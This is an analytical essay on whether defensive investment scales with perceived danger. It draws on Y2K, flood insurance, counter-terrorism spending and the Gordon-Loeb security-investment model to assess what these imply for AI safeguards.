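# Do societies defend themselves in proportion to perceived danger? The computer-security record and what it implies for AI safeguards

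## The claim and the argument behind it

Societies tend to put more money, time and effort into protecting themselves when a danger frightens them more. Some writers on catastrophic risk therefore expect the safeguards around a dangerous technology to grow roughly in step with the harm that people believe it can do. By this reasoning, as artificial intelligence (AI) systems become able to do more damage, developers would test them harder and governments would write stricter rules. People who worry about AI could then leave much of the work to the ordinary reactions of firms, voters and officials. But if the forecast is wrong, the danger can outgrow the defences for years, even while the defences visibly improve.

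The forecast can be checked against the long record of computer security, because firms and governments have been deciding for decades how much to spend on stopping attackers. Most of the damage in that record is lost money and disrupted service. Deaths are rare, so "lethality" here means the severity of any harm.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, an exploit is a working method of attacking through that flaw, and a patch is a correction that fixes it. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In a breach, intruders steal or expose an organisation's data, or hold its data or systems to ransom.

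### Three readings of "scales"

People who say that safeguards scale with danger may mean any of three things. The weakest is only that defensive investment goes up when a danger looks worse. Defensive investment covers money, staff and time, the benefits people forgo for safety, and how quickly they apply fixes they already have.

On a stronger reading of the claim, societies defend themselves in proportion to perceived danger. The response elasticity measures this as the percentage change in defensive investment for each 1 per cent change in perceived harm. An elasticity of 1 means strict proportion. At 0.5, a danger that looks 10 per cent worse leads to about 5 per cent more defensive investment.

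A defence is sufficient if residual harm, the expected damage that remains after the defence is in place, does not rise as the danger grows.

Some invented numbers show how these come apart. Suppose attacks on a country's hospitals would cost 100 million dollars a year if nobody defended against them. The hospitals spend 10 million on defence, which stops half the damage and leaves 50 million. Suppose too that each doubling of spending cuts the share of damage that gets through by two fifths. Now the danger quadruples, to 400 million, and everybody sees that it has. (Over a change this large the small percentage steps compound, so at an elasticity of 0.5 four times the danger brings twice the spending.)

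| Response elasticity | Spending ($m) | Share of damage that gets through | Residual harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 10 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30% | 120 |
| 1 | 40 | 18% | 72 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 11% | 43 |

Spending rises in every case, so direction holds. With an elasticity of 0.5, the hospitals double their defences and still lose more than twice as much as before. If they raise spending in strict proportion to the danger, their losses still rise from 50 million to 72 million. Their losses fall below the old level only if they raise spending faster than the danger rises. If better defensive technology meant that each doubling of spending cut the share of attacks getting through by four fifths, hospitals with an elasticity of 0.5 would lose 40 million, and sufficiency would hold without proportion.

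Let *e* be the response elasticity, and let *b* be the percentage fall in the share that gets through for each one per cent rise in spending. Residual harm varies as the danger raised to the power 1 − *eb*, so it grows with the danger whenever *eb* is below 1. In the table *b* is about 0.74, so the hospitals need an elasticity of about 1.36 to keep residual harm from growing. A study of spending alone can establish *e*, but not whether the spending is enough.

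The response lag, which is the time between a danger appearing and the defence against it being in place, also matters. The hospitals lose 200 million a year (half of 400 million) until the new spending takes effect, however large the budget they have just approved. A short lag may matter more than a large budget when the worst harm comes early or is permanent.

### Actual, perceived and suffered harm

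The elasticity measures the response to perceived harm, which is how likely and how severe the people who decide on defences believe a harm to be. The actual danger may be larger or smaller. Suppose the threat to the hospitals quadruples but their managers believe it has only doubled. Managers who respond in strict proportion will double their spending, and the hospitals will lose 120 million, the same as they would with well-informed managers and an elasticity of 0.5. An observer who sees only the danger and the budget cannot tell whether the managers underrate the threat or respond to it less than proportionally. The remedies differ because better information helps managers who underrate the threat but does little for those who know the threat and prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

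Suffered harm is damage the decision-maker has already experienced. A hospital that has lost its records to an attacker and a hospital that has read about the attack in a bulletin may face the same danger next year but react differently. Researchers who measured patching after the Code Red worm of 2001 remarked that it takes a catastrophe to prompt action. If suffered harm is the main reason societies defend themselves, safeguards come after the damage. Society can tolerate that delay when losses are small and frequent, but not when the disaster happens only once, because the safeguards would come too late to help.

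### The four premises

To get from human alarm to safe AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. People perceive a greater danger as greater, and do so in time.
2. Greater perceived danger brings proportionately more defence.
3. That defence reduces harm enough, and soon enough.
4. What holds in computer security holds for AI.

Each of these premises can be false while the others are true. People may underrate a danger, as several well-known biases incline them to, and then respond in proportion to their mistaken belief. They may see the danger clearly but decline to pay for protection because the damage would fall on someone else. Or they may spend heavily on measures that do not work. The premise about computer security is different because it concerns what we can learn about one field from another's history, and direct evidence on AI safeguards could partly replace it.

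### The case for optimism

Stefan Schubert (2016) argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that forecasters often underrate how far people will go to avert a disaster. He called this error "sleepwalk bias" because these forecasters imagine a society sleepwalking into catastrophe. His examples are Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, predictions of environmental disaster and resource scarcity, and the Y2K bug. He wrote that most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked with determination and ingenuity to prevent it.

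Schubert offered two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A strict prediction is what a forecaster would bet on, whereas a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. Listeners can dismiss a warning because they know that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster motivates them more, which makes the disaster less likely, so such predictions are too pessimistic as bets. Schubert concluded that people who fear an existential disaster, one that threatens humanity's survival or long-term future, may fail to appreciate the enormous efforts others will make to avoid it.

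Schubert returned to the idea in a comment on Tadepalli's *General equilibrium thinking* (2022), an essay on how the rest of the world adjusts to one's own actions. An analyst can assume that investment against a risk will stay constant or follow its current trend, or that people will readjust when new evidence arrives, such as a warning shot (a smaller incident that reveals a larger danger). Schubert cited the social theorist Jon Elster, who holds that we generally underrate this readjustment.

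*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, recommends conditional forecasts as a remedy, with one probability of disaster if society does nothing and another if it regulates strictly. Some of the wide disagreement about AI risk might then turn out to be disagreement about how society will respond. A reader of the essay added that an unconditional forecast can still be accurate if it matches the risk that remains after people react to it. Suppose a forecast of 60 per cent would frighten people into cutting the risk to 20 per cent, and a forecast of 20 per cent would let them relax until the risk reached 50 per cent. If the reaction follows a straight line between those points, the accurate forecast is about 37 per cent, so the chance of disaster is still more than one in three even though people respond strongly to danger.

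Schubert hedged his argument. He noted that specialists in existential risk may have already corrected for the bias, or overcorrected, and that optimistic predictions can also defeat themselves by persuading people to stop working on the problem. He also listed conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely. People may fail to perceive the danger because the catastrophe comes too fast, is hard to observe, or isn't salient enough to displace more immediate concerns. Conflict and free-riding can hold back defence even when everyone sees the danger. The problem may also prove technically harder than people first thought, which weakens their defence. He included the financial crisis and, "possibly", artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) among the dangers that are hard to observe, so his argument allows for AI to be an exception.

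A reader of the 2016 post offered a bolder version of the claim from Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*. Adams's "Law of Slow Moving Disasters" holds that humanity finds a way out whenever it can see a slow-moving disaster coming. His examples were the famine that Malthus foresaw, nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil and the American debt. Other readers objected that Malthus had predicted famine only if population growth was unlimited, and that the peaceful collapse of the Soviet Union surprised nearly everyone, so it hardly counts as a disaster that people saw coming and found a way to avoid. Schubert replied that he was offering one consideration against pessimism, while Adams had given an overall judgment. He allowed that stronger considerations might outweigh his and that we might be too optimistic on balance.

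Another reader offered counterexamples, including the diplomats of 1914, who had more than a month to stop a war, and the half-empty lifeboats of the *Titanic*. Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens, only claimed that people on average expect it more often than it occurs. Settling a claim about averages takes a representative sample of past predictions and their outcomes, not lists of examples from either side. One commenter noted that such a sample is hard to assemble.

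Matthew Barnett applied the argument to AI most fully in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He observed that many stories of AI catastrophe rest on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". As evidence against it, he cited that year's executive order from President Biden, British summit on AI safety, congressional hearings and public letters from scientists, all of which came while AI's economic effects were still tiny. He expected rules to become stricter and broader as capabilities and public fears grew, because people think ahead, often listen to experts and naturally care about not dying. He also expected AI to improve noticeably over years, which would give people time to study its failures. He gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

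Barnett was confident that societies would respond to the danger, but much less sure that their response would be enough. He conceded that the world might act aggressively and barely change the probability of extinction, because the measures were badly designed or because the technical problem was too hard for any normal amount of regulation, though he saw no strong evidence that it was that hard. He also cited a 1998 American copyright law that banned breaking digital locks. Some critics think it discouraged research on cryptography and so made computers less secure, with only a minor effect on copying.

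Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, doubt even that greater perceived danger will lead to stronger defences. In the book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* calls the hope that one large shock would make the world respond competently "a fantasy". It says a clear and frightening warning might bring a minimal response, or one that backfires, and compares this with the handling of COVID. Unlike Barnett, who fears clumsy rules, Yudkowsky and Soares fear that accurate perception of the danger will lead to hardly any useful defence.

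### Averted or exaggerated

Schubert's Y2K example shares a weakness with most evidence of this kind, which is that a disaster people averted looks the same afterwards as one that was never coming. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Forecasters predicted widespread failures on 1 January 2000, but very little broke that day. Estimates of the worldwide cost of preparing range from about 300 billion US dollars (The Conversation, *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*) to as much as 500 billion (economist John Quiggin, *The Y2K scare*, 2005).

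In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the Y2K repairs necessary and successful. The United States had spent an estimated $100 billion, and hundreds of glitches had caused no serious disruption. Quiggin concluded that most of the money was wasted, and he explained why so few people had an interest in finding out whether it was. People who recommended full repairs could credit the repairs for a quiet New Year, while those who recommended waiting and fixing failures as they appeared stood to gain little if that worked and faced blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if it did not.

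The best evidence comes from places that did little, such as Italy. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and repairs covered only critical systems, yet Italy had as little disruption as the United States. The Senate committee found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and suggested that countries that started late had done more in the last two months than anyone noticed, helped by what the early starters had learned. Quiggin found this explanation hard to reconcile with the official account of the danger, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices.

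The committee's own figures support Quiggin on the chips inside lifts, vehicles and other equipment. Forecasts from late 1998 and early 1999 predicted that 2 to 3 per cent of these chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, at least two thousand times lower. The case that repairs were wasteful is weaker for systems that organisations could not run without, and Quiggin himself would have repaired those in advance.

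Y2K is therefore good evidence that fear leads to spending, but not that the spending prevented a catastrophe. It also shows that fear can be only loosely related to the facts. In a separate blog post, *Y2K*, Quiggin contrasted the episode with climate change, where decades of research had failed to move governments to vigorous action, while almost no peer-reviewed work had assessed how serious the bug was. Y2K was also an easy case because it had a known date and no opponent was looking for a way around the repairs.

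A researcher who wants to tell an averted disaster from an imagined one needs to compare defenders who faced the same danger but put different amounts of effort into defence, as Italy and the United States did. Software vulnerabilities allow many such comparisons, because thousands of organisations can have the same flaw on their machines, and some patch it within days while others leave it open for months.

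## How danger comes to be perceived

An organisation that leaves a known flaw open for months may not believe that anyone will attack it. The first premise of the optimistic argument is that people recognise greater dangers as greater, and do so in time. Psychologists have been studying how people judge risks since the 1970s, and their findings give reason to expect that people will overestimate some harms and underestimate others.

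### Ease of recall, dread and neglected odds

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. It usually works, but it leads people to overestimate dangers that make memorable stories. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes a 1978 study in which people estimated how many deaths various causes produce. They knew roughly which causes killed many people and which killed few, but they greatly overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely followed the papers' selection, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. The correlations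 don't show whether the coverage caused the errors, since editors also print what readers already find frightening.

Slovic and his colleagues also asked people to rate hazards on many qualities, and several of the ratings rose and fell together. People most feared hazards that they felt unable to control and that could kill many at once. Slovic called this cluster of qualities dread, and the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. American safety rules show a similar pattern. Stewart and Mueller's *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending* lists what dozens of rules cost for each life they were expected to save. The 1989 asbestos ban cost about $132 million per life, while a 1984 rule on seat belts and air bags cost about $100,000. Stewart and Mueller attribute the pattern partly to dread, but also to lobbying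 and poor coordination between agencies.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called a related error "probability neglect". When a possible outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on it and pay little attention to how unlikely it is. Officials can build the same mistake into their procedures. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) describes a scoring system that the US Department of Homeland Security often used to decide which sites to protect. Assessors gave each site up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack combined, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. Risk analysts normally multiply these factors, so an attack with no chance of happening gets a risk score of zero. Under the department's method, a site that nobody would ever attack could rank higher for protection than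 one that terrorists were certain to attack.

People can also underestimate how much worse a larger disaster is. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, cites an experiment in which one war killed eight times as many people as another, but participants treated it as only twice as large. If perceived harm always grew that slowly, defences strictly proportional to it would only double when the danger grew eightfold.

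Near misses can also mislead people, who may take the lack of a disaster as evidence of safety. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, there had been signs of trouble with the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. But shuttles kept returning safely, and Rendall notes that NASA officials grew increasingly nonchalant about small flaws. Twenty-four safe flights are weaker evidence than they seem, because even if one flight in 50 ended in disaster, a programme would have about a 62 per cent chance of completing its first 24 without losing a shuttle. Yudkowsky argues in NASA's defence that the O-rings stand out only in hindsight. To prevent the accident, managers would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious at the time, which would have cost far more than fixing one seal.

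### Small hazards as an upper bound

Yudkowsky drew a bolder conclusion from research on floods. Kates wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains are "prisoners of their experience", and that recent floods seem to set an upper limit on the losses managers think they need to worry about. Burton and colleagues reported in 1978 that dams and levees make floods rarer, which apparently makes people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The floods that still come then do so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises.

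Yudkowsky inferred that people treat the worst hazard they have experienced as the worst that can happen, rather than reasoning from small hazards to the possibility of large ones. People who regularly suffer small floods guard against floods of that size, and when levees stop the small floods, people build houses on the flood plain. Since humanity has never gone through an extinction, he expected people to underrate that risk too. If he is right, a society could respond sensibly to every hazard it meets and still be unprepared for the largest. Preventing small disasters would even leave it less prepared, because people would have fewer reminders of the large one.

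The studies support only part of this. Kates offered the upper limit as a tentative explanation for people's weak reaction to flood warnings. The finding about levees shows that protection against small floods can leave people worse off, but people might build behind a levee because the land is useful or because they expect government compensation. A direct test would compare people who had lived through large floods with people who had lived through small ones.

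Nuclear war fits Yudkowsky's argument less well. Rendall reports two online surveys from 2018 in which Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent. In Russian surveys between 2015 and 2018, at least three quarters of respondents said that a nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction. People can evidently believe in a harm far larger than any they have experienced, though in this case they had Hiroshima and Nagasaki as examples.

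When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. So the strict version of the upper-bound argument looks wrong, but a weaker version still stands, in which people can rate an unfamiliar danger as both likely and terrible and still treat it as less urgent than familiar ones.

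### Flood insurance after a flood

The best evidence on how experience changes perceived harm comes from flood insurance in the United States. Ordinary home insurance does not cover floods, so households decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for affected households after a flood. When more households buy insurance after a flood, the most likely reason is that they now think another flood is more probable.

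Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases from 1990 to 2007 in communities that together held about 93 per cent of the US population. He compared policies per person in each community with the level in the year before a flood, controlling for fixed differences between communities and for trends in each state. Purchases were 8 per cent higher in the year of the flood and peaked at 9 per cent higher the year after. They then declined, and after nine years he could no longer distinguish them from the pre-flood level. These are relative changes, so a town with 100 policies would rise to about 109 and then fall back.

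The danger itself had hardly changed. One more flood added little to the decades of records that most communities already had. Gallagher simulated households that used the whole record back to 1958, but their beliefs did not follow the pattern of real insurance purchases. Households that forget old floods, or that moved in recently and never learned of them, fit the pattern better. The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Insurance fell back faster in growing communities, but purchases did not jump more in counties where many people were moving in.

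Gallagher also comes close to the missing test of the upper-bound argument. He split floods at the median damage per person and found that households bought about as much insurance after the less damaging floods as after the more damaging ones. If the worst flood in memory limited what people feared, a more damaging flood should have raised that limit and led households to buy more policies. People seem to have learned that floods happen without learning much about how bad they can be. But Gallagher counted policies, not the amount of cover, so he would have missed households that bought larger policies after more damaging floods.

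People protect themselves more after a flood, as the claim that safeguards scale with danger would predict. But their response shows no sign of being proportional to the damage, and it wears off within a decade even though the danger has not changed.

More encouragingly, households that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded community also bought more insurance. Their response was about one third as large and lasted six years. Distance from the flood made no difference within a television market, which suggests that households were responding to news coverage rather than to the sight of high water nearby. (Press attention also affects how firms react to a breach.) People can therefore learn from harm that others suffer, but they learn less from it than from their own. The households also reacted just as much when the flooded community's history of flooding was unlike theirs.

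### Relief and preparedness

Households buy their own insurance, but governments pay for most defence against large disasters, and politicians have to expect some reward for that spending. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They then estimated how each kind of spending changed the vote for the president's party, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

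Voters rewarded relief spending. A rise from $1 to $10 per person in a county brought the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote, which works out to roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain in votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of later damage. That estimate is an average over past projects, and they accept that the next project might return less. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

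Healy and Malhotra tried to find out why voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Impatience in the usual sense does not seem to be the reason, since spending in the year before an election affected votes about as much as spending over three years. Voters responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, not to shared benefits such as clearing debris or repairing public buildings. Nearly all preparedness spending is also shared, so there was too little direct spending to tell whether voters would reward preparedness money given to them individually.

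Their figures also show that when damage in a county rose by 1 per cent, government spending on relief rose by about 0.07 per cent and spending on preparedness did not rise measurably. Relief had no significant effect on later damage, so it hardly counts as defensive investment. On this evidence, even the weakest version of the claim, that more danger brings more defence, fails for ordinary disasters.

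Very large disasters may be different. Experts had warned repeatedly that levees in California's Central Valley were unsafe, but the state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The next year, 64 per cent of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Such concern may not last. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The first survey let people choose two priorities and the second only one, so the true fall was smaller than 28 percentage points.

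Later research disputes the claim that voters will not pay for prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underrate public support for preparedness. Research by Bechtel, summarised in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), attributed opposition to missing or mistaken information about the advantages of preparedness, not to a lack of personal experience with disasters. If that is right, better information could build some of the support for preparedness that now comes only after a catastrophe. But Healy and Malhotra measured votes, and people who favour levees when told of the benefits may still not think of them on election day.

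### When the response exceeds the measured harm

Americans reacted to terrorism in the opposite way. Federal spending on homeland security rose from about $20 billion in 2001 to $75 billion in 2009. Mueller and Stewart put the total increase over the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001 at more than a trillion dollars, including spending by states and businesses and costs such as airport delays. Terrorists had killed an average of 104 people a year in the United States from 1970 to 2001, nearly all of them in two attacks. In an earlier study, Mueller and Stewart assumed, as a best estimate, that the extra federal spending halved this toll, saving 52 lives a year at $617 million each. If it saved 500 lives a year, each would still have cost $64 million. American regulators typically accept a cost of between $1 million and $10 million to save a life.

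In 2011 they reversed the calculation and asked how many attacks would have to be attempted for the new measures to be worth $75 billion a year. They generously assumed that older measures and an alert public already removed half the risk and that the new spending removed a further 45 percentage points.

| Loss from one attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|---|
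| $100 million | Car bomb in Times Square, had it gone off | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central, New York | 1 every 30 years |

The last row shows how much the case for the budget depends on rare and enormous attacks. Someone who thought that terrorists would otherwise explode a nuclear bomb in Manhattan every 20 years could defend the whole budget, if it did prevent such attacks. Mueller and Stewart answer that most of the money went to guarding against much smaller attacks, such as bombs set off by amateurs.

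The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, used a higher value of $15 million per life and still calculated that domestic counter-terrorism would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to be worthwhile. Terrorists kill about a dozen people a year. As with the Y2K repairs, the low death toll does not measure how much harm the defences prevented, but to be worthwhile they would have to prevent nearly 400 deaths for every one that occurs.

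Defences again increased as expected, but this time by far more than the measured harm seems to warrant, and spending was still high eight years after the attacks. It may have stayed high partly because a government must make an effort to shrink a department it has created, whereas a household has to decide every year whether to renew its flood policy.

### Spending that follows fear

A defender of the claim can say that the terrorism case is exactly what it predicts, because the claim concerns perceived harm, and Americans perceived an enormous threat and paid for an enormous defence. It is also not obviously foolish to pay extra to prevent the deaths that people dread most. *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (2014), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, allows that there is a plausible case for spending more to save 100 people from terrorists than to save 100 from traffic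 accidents, but adds that this does not justify unlimited spending.

This objection is partly right, and counter-terrorism is good evidence that fear can produce a lot of defence. But if safeguards depend on fear, they protect people only where the fear matches the danger. Money and attention are limited, so excessive fear of one hazard can also weaken the defences against another. Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, and Healy and Malhotra think the shift of priorities towards terrorism explains the fall. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Slower airport security also led some travellers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying, and by one estimate this caused about 500 extra road deaths a year.

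The defence also becomes circular if the only evidence of how much people feared terrorism is how much they spent on preventing it. Opinion polls offer a separate but crude measure. In 1998, 84 per cent of Americans already called international terrorism a critical threat, and after the attacks 91 per cent did. Federal spending on homeland security nearly tripled between 2001 and 2007. But these polls measure how many people are worried, not how worried they are, so nobody can calculate a response elasticity from them.

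### How AI ranks among public concerns

Polls on AI have the same limitation, but they show a gap between worry and priority like the one researchers found with nuclear war. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) gives the share as 64 per cent, from an October poll. In a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Yet voters' top priorities before that autumn's congressional elections were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to Saad (2026) in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in a survey covered in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, although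 it had risen faster than any other issue over the previous year and had passed guns, climate change and abortion. Public concern is therefore rising, as the optimists expect, but from a low level.

Which harms people have in mind matters as much as how many people are worried. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that include advocacy groups and were arguing for a campaign built on everyday harms, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Their result does fit the research on availability, since most people can picture losing a job. Gallup's figures on workers point the same way. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing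 Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27 per cent worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over jobs and children will also produce rules that reduce the worst risks. This might happen if the same rules serve both purposes, as a duty to test models before release could. But retraining schemes could equally satisfy voters worried about their jobs, and these would do nothing to stop an AI system from helping an attacker.

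Developers and officials, not the public, make most of the decisions about AI safeguards, and they can see test results and incident reports that voters never hear about. Even with better information, specialists have not always recognised the danger quickly, and AI's ability to hack computers has improved faster than experts forecast.

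## What economic theory predicts defenders will spend

Even with a perfect forecast of a danger, defenders would still have to decide how much protection to buy. Economists usually assume that they keep spending as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. Defenders who follow this rule spend more against most dangers as the stakes rise, but not necessarily in proportion, and they will often let the remaining harm grow.

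### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) applies this rule to a firm with information to protect, such as a customer list. The firm multiplies the chance of an attack by the damage a successful attack would do. The result, *L*, is the loss it would expect if every attack succeeded. For example, if there is a one-in-ten chance of an attack that could cost $10 million, *L* is $1 million.

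Gordon and Loeb use "vulnerability" to mean a probability rather than a particular flaw. It is the chance, *v*, that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security, in which case the firm expects to lose *vL*. If the firm spends *z*, the chance falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), the breach probability. Each extra dollar lowers this probability by less than the one before, and no finite sum reduces it to zero.

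The firm gains the reduction in its expected loss and pays for the defence, so it chooses *z* to maximise

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

It does best to stop where one more dollar saves exactly one dollar. Finding that point takes a formula for *S*, and one that Gordon and Loeb use is

S = v / (az + 1)^b

Here *a* measures how far each dollar goes, and *b* measures how steeply the breach probability falls as spending builds up. One more dollar then saves the firm vabL / (az + 1)^(b+1). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for *z* gives

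z = [(vabL)^(1/(b+1)) − 1] / a

If *vabL* is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the firm spends nothing.

For a firm with *v* = 0.5, *a* = 0.0002 and *b* = 1, the first 5,000 dollars spent on security cut the breach probability from 50 to 25 per cent, and the next 5,000 cut it only to about 17 per cent. The table gives the best spending at different values of *L*, in dollars.

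| *L* | Expected loss with no spending | Best spending | Spending as share of that loss | Residual expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0% | 5,000 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 45,000 | 9% | 50,000 |
| 4 million | 2 million | 95,000 | 4.75% | 100,000 |

When *L* rises from 1 million to 4 million, the firm roughly doubles its spending, a response elasticity of about 0.54. Its residual loss also doubles, from 50,000 to 100,000. To hold the loss at 50,000, the firm would have to spend 195,000. That is an extra 100,000 to save 50,000, so a firm that counts only its own money will not do it.

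The response is stronger for small dangers. Just above the threshold of 10,000, spending rises proportionately faster than the danger, and its share of the expected loss peaks at 25 per cent when *L* is 40,000. Beyond that point the share falls. The residual loss grows throughout, even where spending rises faster than the danger.

Residual harm grows with the danger whatever the value of *b*, the exponent in Gordon and Loeb's formula. As with the hospitals, it stops growing only if the response elasticity times the effectiveness of spending reaches 1. For a firm that spends the best amount under this formula, that product is *b*/(*b* + 1), which is always below 1. With *b* = 3, a fourfold rise in the danger still leaves the firm with about 41 per cent more residual harm.

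Gordon and Loeb opened their paper with a survey in which 91 per cent of organisations had detected a breach within a year, and they took the losses as a sign that many firms were spending too little. In their own model, however, a firm that spends the optimal 45,000 dollars is still breached by one attack in 20, so breaches alone cannot show that a firm underspent.

### When each dollar works better

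Gordon and Loeb also considered a formula in which protection does not run into such steep diminishing returns:

S = v^(az + 1)

With the same *v* and *a*, every 5,000 dollars now halves the breach probability, however much the firm has already spent. The firm's optimal spending is about 30,600 dollars when *L* is 1 million and about 40,600 when it is 4 million. Its residual loss is about 7,200 in both cases. Quadrupling the danger therefore raises optimal spending by only a third, and the firm is worse off only by the extra 10,000 dollars it paid.

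Whether spending keeps up with danger matters less than how well the spending works. Gordon and Loeb chose their two formulas partly for mathematical convenience, and *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) points out that there is no reason to think either formula describes a real system.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson gave a reason to expect slow progress against determined attackers. His example is a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests the program for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug in that year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that they include the attacker's bug is only about 1 per cent. (Anderson gave 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, but his assumptions imply the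 smaller figures.) He acknowledged that defenders can sometimes do much better by removing a whole family of bugs with one fix, such as an improvement to the compiler that turns source code into a working program.

Under the formula with the more favorable returns, a firm may do best to spend nothing on protecting a very vulnerable system. Spending raises *v* to a higher power, which hardly lowers it when *v* is already close to 1. In Gordon and Loeb's example, with *a* = 0.00001 and *L* = 400,000, the firm spends nothing if its vulnerability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. At a vulnerability of 0.4, it expects to lose 160,000 without protection and spends about 42,000. At 0.9, the expected loss rises to 360,000, but the firm spends nothing. As an example of information too exposed to be worth protecting, they describe a company's plan to sell a division that so many people know about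 that monitoring them all would cost more than the secret is worth.

If more skilled attackers raise the vulnerability of a firm's system from 0.4 to 0.9, a well-informed and rational firm may stop defending it, which contradicts even the weakest version of the claim that safeguards scale with danger. The firm might protect itself in another way, such as by keeping less information there, but the model doesn't include that choice.

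### The 37 per cent ceiling

Under both formulas, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the loss the firm would expect with no further spending. (Here *e* is the constant, about 2.718, not the response elasticity.) For the first formula, the largest possible share is (b/(b+1))^(b+1), which is 25 per cent when *b* is 1 and rises towards 37 per cent as *b* grows. Most firms should spend far less. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applied to every breach function that met their assumptions.

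Gordon and Loeb's limit on spending does not hold in general. Kjell Hausken published the first counterexamples, but he dropped several of their assumptions, including that returns always diminish. Willemson kept the original assumptions and found cases where a firm should spend up to half of its expected loss. When he relaxed a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve relating spending to risk, he found cases where the firm should spend arbitrarily close to the full expected loss. His formulas start from threats that a large enough sum removes completely. If 90 dollars of work eliminates an expected loss of 100 dollars, and spending less achieves proportionately less, the firm should pay the 90.

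The ceiling still holds for a narrower class of breach functions. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved it for all functions that are "log-convex", meaning that each additional dollar reduces the remaining breach probability by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it.

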